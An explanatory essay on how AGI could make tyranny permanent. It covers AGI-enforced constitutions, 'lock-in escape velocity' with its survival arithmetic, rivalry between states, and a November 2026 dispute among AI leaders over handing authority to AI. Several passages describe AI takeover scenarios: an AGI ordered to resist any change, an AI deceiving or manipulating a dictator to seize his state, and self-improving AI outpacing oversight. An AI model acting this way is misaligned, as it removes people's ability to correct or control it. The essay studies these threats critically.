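To last, an institution first has to store its goals without loss. Computers can do this very well. Suppose ten sites each keep a copy, each has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, and the other sites replace any lost copy. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten within a billion years is about 1 in 100 billion. But if some disaster has even a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying every copy at once, the goals will probably be gone within a million years. The sites therefore have to be far apart and different from one another.

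But preserving a text doesn't preserve its meaning. The US Constitution has guaranteed "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court allowed racial segregation under those words in 1896 and forbade it in public schools in 1954. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a constitution along with an AGI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it.

The second step is to give that AGI power. In MacAskill's summary, it might run the country directly, or every military and police machine might obey the constitution, consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear, and stop anyone from building machines that don't obey.

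These machines would have to keep learning, and what they learned might gradually change their goals. The third step is to reload the original AGI from time to time and have it check the others. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two of the American founders, whenever judges disagreed about the Constitution. Returning to the original prevents small errors from building up. If each generation of officials passed on 99% of the founders' aims, only about 37% would remain after a hundred generations. A generation that learned the aims directly from the founders would start with 99%, however many generations had come before it.

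A restored original would know nothing about the intervening thousand years, which complicates the check. Somebody would have to explain what had changed before it could judge whether a new practice violated the constitution. The machines under inspection might be the only ones able to explain, and they could leave things out. If the original instead spent years studying the new world, its own goals might drift. The institution could brief many fresh copies separately, using different sources, and compare their answers. That would help, but nobody has tried it with anything like an AGI.

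Finally, the institution has to survive rebellion, attack and natural disasters. This would combine the earlier steps, and each way the institution could end would be blocked under a different condition.

| Exit route | How AI enforcement could close it | What that requires |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Machines detect and suppress it | Robots that can control cities and maintain themselves |
| Defection | Machines replace soldiers, police and officials | AGI that reliably keeps the goals its makers gave it |
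| Economic pressure | Machines do the work | AGI and robots as cheap as people |
| Outside defeat | No rival is strong enough | One dominant power, or weapons that strongly favour defenders |
| Death of a ruler | The stored AGI continues his policies | A ruler willing to let a machine succeed him |

No past regime closed all five. Hitler's and Kim Il-sung's governments both depended on human officers and had stronger foreign enemies.

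### Caplan's two conditions

Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion about lasting tyranny without assuming AGI. In highlights from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), which he posted on Econlib while the book was in preparation, he named two dangers: any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession, and movement towards world government.

Some of the technology he had in mind was biological. Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* quotes his suggestion that a totalitarian regime might use genetic testing to defend itself, since political views are partly heritable. This would work badly, because genes are a weak predictor of any one person's politics.

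A stored AGI would solve the problem of succession much more directly, and MacAskill describes several other solutions. Rulers might stop ageing, and they might modify their own minds so that they could never doubt their beliefs. In his most vivid hypothetical, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s, or trains an AI to imitate him closely, and then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

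A regime could also design its subjects to support it. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely supported him would not need to watch or threaten them. Such a society would be Ord's third kind of dystopia, the kind that most or all of its people want. It would be the hardest kind to leave, because few or none of them would want to.

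MacAskill thinks lock-in might not need Caplan's world government. One country could entrench its own constitution and later come to dominate the others. Two countries could sign a treaty and have AGI enforce it in both, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that every government kept whatever territory it had. Freer neighbours, which Caplan thought would demoralise a dictator's heirs, could hardly do the same to a stored AGI that never changed its goals.

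Caplan also warned, in a later Econlib post, that exaggerated fear of disaster could become the reason for creating a world government. MacAskill describes a version of this in which the fear is justified. If AI suddenly made it easy to build biological weapons, leaders would have a good reason to watch everyone closely, and the same surveillance would help them stay in power.

### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

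A ruler could build a permanent institution in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably keep power for ten years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will keep power for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. Brief control could grow into permanent control this way, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to rule for ever.

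Whether this works depends on how quickly the rulers' risk of losing power falls. The next table compares three regimes that each have a 10% chance of losing power in their first ten years.

| Chance of still being in power after | 10% risk every ten years | Periods double in length, 10% risk in each | Periods double in length, risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years | 48% | 73% | 83% |
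| 1,270 years | Practically 0 | 48% | 81% |
| About 10 million years | Practically 0 | 12% | 81% |

The regime in the last column has about an 81% chance of never losing power:

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × … ≈ 0.81

The middle column shows that doubling the length of each period isn't enough by itself to make the regime permanent. If every period, however long, carries the same 10% risk, the regime will eventually fall, although it may take millions of years.

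A regime has a real chance of lasting forever if and only if its risks of falling in all future periods add up to a finite total. In the last column, they add up to 20%. If the risk were instead 10% in the first period, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, the total would grow without limit and the regime would also fall eventually. It would still have a 47% chance of lasting a thousand periods.

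A danger that the regime can't reduce below some level has the same effect. If the risk halves every century but never falls below 0.1%, the regime has about a 30% chance of lasting 100,000 years, and its chance of lasting longer keeps falling. The strict claim of permanence is therefore fragile, but people living under such a regime would take little comfort in knowing that it would end within a million years.

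Because the risk falls this fast, most of the chance of escape comes early. In the last column, almost nine-tenths of it comes in the first 70 years.

Nobody has evidence that the risk would halve. Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states became more likely to end as they aged through their first two centuries. MacAskill answers this kind of objection by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Past societies kept changing because rulers died, could not choose the next generation's values and could not bind their successors. If technology removed those causes, the historical record would be a poor guide. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on a prediction about technology rather than evidence about regimes.

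Holden Karnofsky argues that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. But in *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes), he lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

MacAskill is more confident. He thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have such lasting effects, and he expects the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to shrink by about a third this century. That estimate covers both good and bad outcomes, including human extinction, so it is not the probability of an endless dystopia.

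### Getting the machine right the first time

Finnveden and colleagues assume that the makers of the AGI can align it, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals they intended. A ruler would need this to hold even in situations he had never imagined, and he would have to be sure of it before giving the AGI control of his army. Reloading a stored copy of the original AGI would reveal whether later machines had changed, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw that was there from the start. The flaw might be an honest mistake or a secret loyalty to one of the engineers.

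An alignment failure could ruin the dictator's plan without freeing his subjects. They might end up under an AI that enforced a garbled version of his constitution or pursued some other goal, and he would have no more power over it than they did. Unreliable alignment therefore makes permanent human tyranny less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make permanent failure less likely. It would help people only if the AI failed in a way that let them regain control, for example by breaking down.

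### Rivals with better technology

Rivalry between countries is probably the greatest obstacle to permanent rule. Japan's Tokugawa government controlled change at home but could not stop other countries from inventing things. From the 1630s it expelled most Europeans, limited foreign trade and forbade its own people to leave. It kept the peace for more than two centuries, but in 1853 American warships arrived with guns that Japan couldn't match, and the government fell within fifteen years.

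MacAskill suggests two reasons why this way out might disappear. Scientists might eventually discover nearly everything there is to discover, after which no rival could develop better weapons. Before then, rapid progress in AI might let one country pull far ahead. A six-month lead would make the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if AI capability doubled every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubled every month.

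That is a large advantage, but it might not be enough. The rival could steal the leader's AI, which is much easier to copy than an army. A country that expected to lose everything might also threaten nuclear war before the leader had a reliable defence. The leader would have to keep its lead, prevent theft and neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons within a fairly short time. If it failed, several powers might survive, and each would have to keep adapting to the others. Defence-dominance could still keep them all in place, but the advantage has often shifted between attackers and defenders, and it's unclear why future weapons should favour defenders for ever.

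### Who may overrule the machine?

A dictator rarely acts alone, so several people might have to agree on the constitution. Each would fear that the others would control the AGI, much as the allies of the autocrats Svolik studied had reason to fear a leader who was growing too strong. They could refuse to let any one person command the AGI, require a vote before it used force, or keep the right to amend its instructions. Each of these safeguards would give later generations some chance to change course.

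MacAskill's example of rule by copies of Stalin may not avoid this problem, even though everyone in power would share the same values. The real Stalin killed about a million people between 1936 and 1938 and purged his own party. Each copy would share his belief that he personally should rule, so each would want to be in charge and would know better than anybody how little it could trust the rest. A copy would keep the peace only if it cared more about the group's rule than its own.

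A single immortal ruler could also change his mind. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might give up power or reflect seriously on his values, but thinks this is less likely because a dictator doesn't have to let anyone around him disagree. If the ruler had a 0.1% chance each year of loosening his control, he would do so after a thousand years on average. Immortality would remove the risk of a bad succession, but it would also give him many more years to reconsider.

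He could prevent this by giving the AGI a constitution that even he couldn't change. But then he would have to obey it himself, with no way to correct a mistake. If he kept the power to overrule it, he might someday use that power to free people, or someone could force him to. Rulers have often hesitated to name an heir because an heir soon becomes a rival, and an AGI that commanded the army would be stronger than any previous heir. Someone who had fought his way to absolute power seems unlikely to give it away while he was alive. He might instead arrange for the AGI to take over when he died, but that would bring back the problem of succession, and nobody could have tested the arrangement beforehand.

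### Could autonomous AI make dictators less secure?

Some writers think advanced AI would weaken autocracies. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that authoritarian states depend on controlling people through fear and loyalty, and that neither works on a machine. A state can't frighten or imprison an AI agent, and the agent can only imitate loyalty to the party. The agent can also copy itself or move across borders, where the secret police can't follow. Automation would also leave the regime with growing numbers of redundant and angry citizens.

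The points about fear and loyalty are less damaging than they seem. A ruler can replace a machine that malfunctions, so he doesn't need to frighten it. He needs machines to behave as he wants, whether or not they feel anything. Their inability to feel loyalty hardly matters if alignment works. If it fails, the ruler is in danger, along with everyone else. Veitch predicts that these systems will be impossible to align, but he gives little technical evidence. The redundant citizens he describes would have more reason to revolt, but they could no longer strike.

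The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a stronger argument. According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of his 2024 book, he points out that it is harder for an AI to gain control of everything in a democracy, which spreads information and decisions among many people, than in a dictatorship, which concentrates them. An AI that deceived or manipulated a dictator might gain control of the whole state, whereas in a democracy it would also have to deal with courts, legislatures, newspapers and local governments.

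This gives a cautious dictator a reason to keep people in charge of his weapons, and those people could still defect and end his rule. But a reckless dictator, or one who feared his generals more than his machines, might hand control to AI anyway. If an AI then took over his state, his subjects would live under a new ruler that never aged.

### The same tools in better hands

The four steps could also lock in a good constitution. The same machines could guarantee elections, protect minorities or refuse to help anyone stage a coup. MacAskill suggests that the American founders might turn out to be an example of beneficial lock-in. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with changes, for more than two centuries. If the United States led the world in AI and built those values into its institutions, the founders might influence the very distant future.

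The founders' constitution also shows the danger of lock-in. It forbade any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Americans abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war. An AI that enforced the constitution's original terms might have preserved slavery for much longer, and some of the founders would have considered that a success. Every past generation has held moral views that later ones found appalling, and ours probably does too.

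Protecting people's ability to change the rules would therefore be safer than protecting particular results. An AGI could ensure that elections took place and that no faction controlled the army, and leave almost everything else to voters. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill describes a benign counterpart to escape velocity, in which a short period of reflection helps a society secure a longer one. A world that kept its options open for ten years could use that time to protect them for twenty more. This has the same mathematics and the same weakness as the tyrant's plan, because a society will eventually lose its openness unless the risk of losing it keeps falling.

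People may not have much time to design such institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while people still thought and negotiated at their usual speed. At that pace, they calculate, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, one of the negotiators, who wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. A permanent constitution would be particularly bad to write in a hurry, so they recommend starting now on agreements to share power and on keeping chip production and data centres spread across several democracies.

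### The dispute of November 2026

People might also hand power to AI voluntarily. Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November 2026) that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars, that if a machine makes better decisions and saves lives, refusing to use it may be wrong. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has also defended human control.

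Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by the article. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

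None of the executives publicly defended a permanent handover, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle where a task ends and government begins. In Sienicki and Sienicki's slow route to disempowerment, every decision an institution hands over could count as a task. Whether people can reverse a handover matters more for lock-in. A city can withdraw a self-driving car, but the AGI in Finnveden and colleagues' argument would control the army and have orders to resist any change.

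Building the next generation of AI may be the hardest task to classify. Anthropic said that Claude already wrote more than 90% of its code in September and that this speeds up work on Claude's successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Amodei wants people to supervise this work closely, because AI that improves itself with too little oversight could advance faster than anyone can control.
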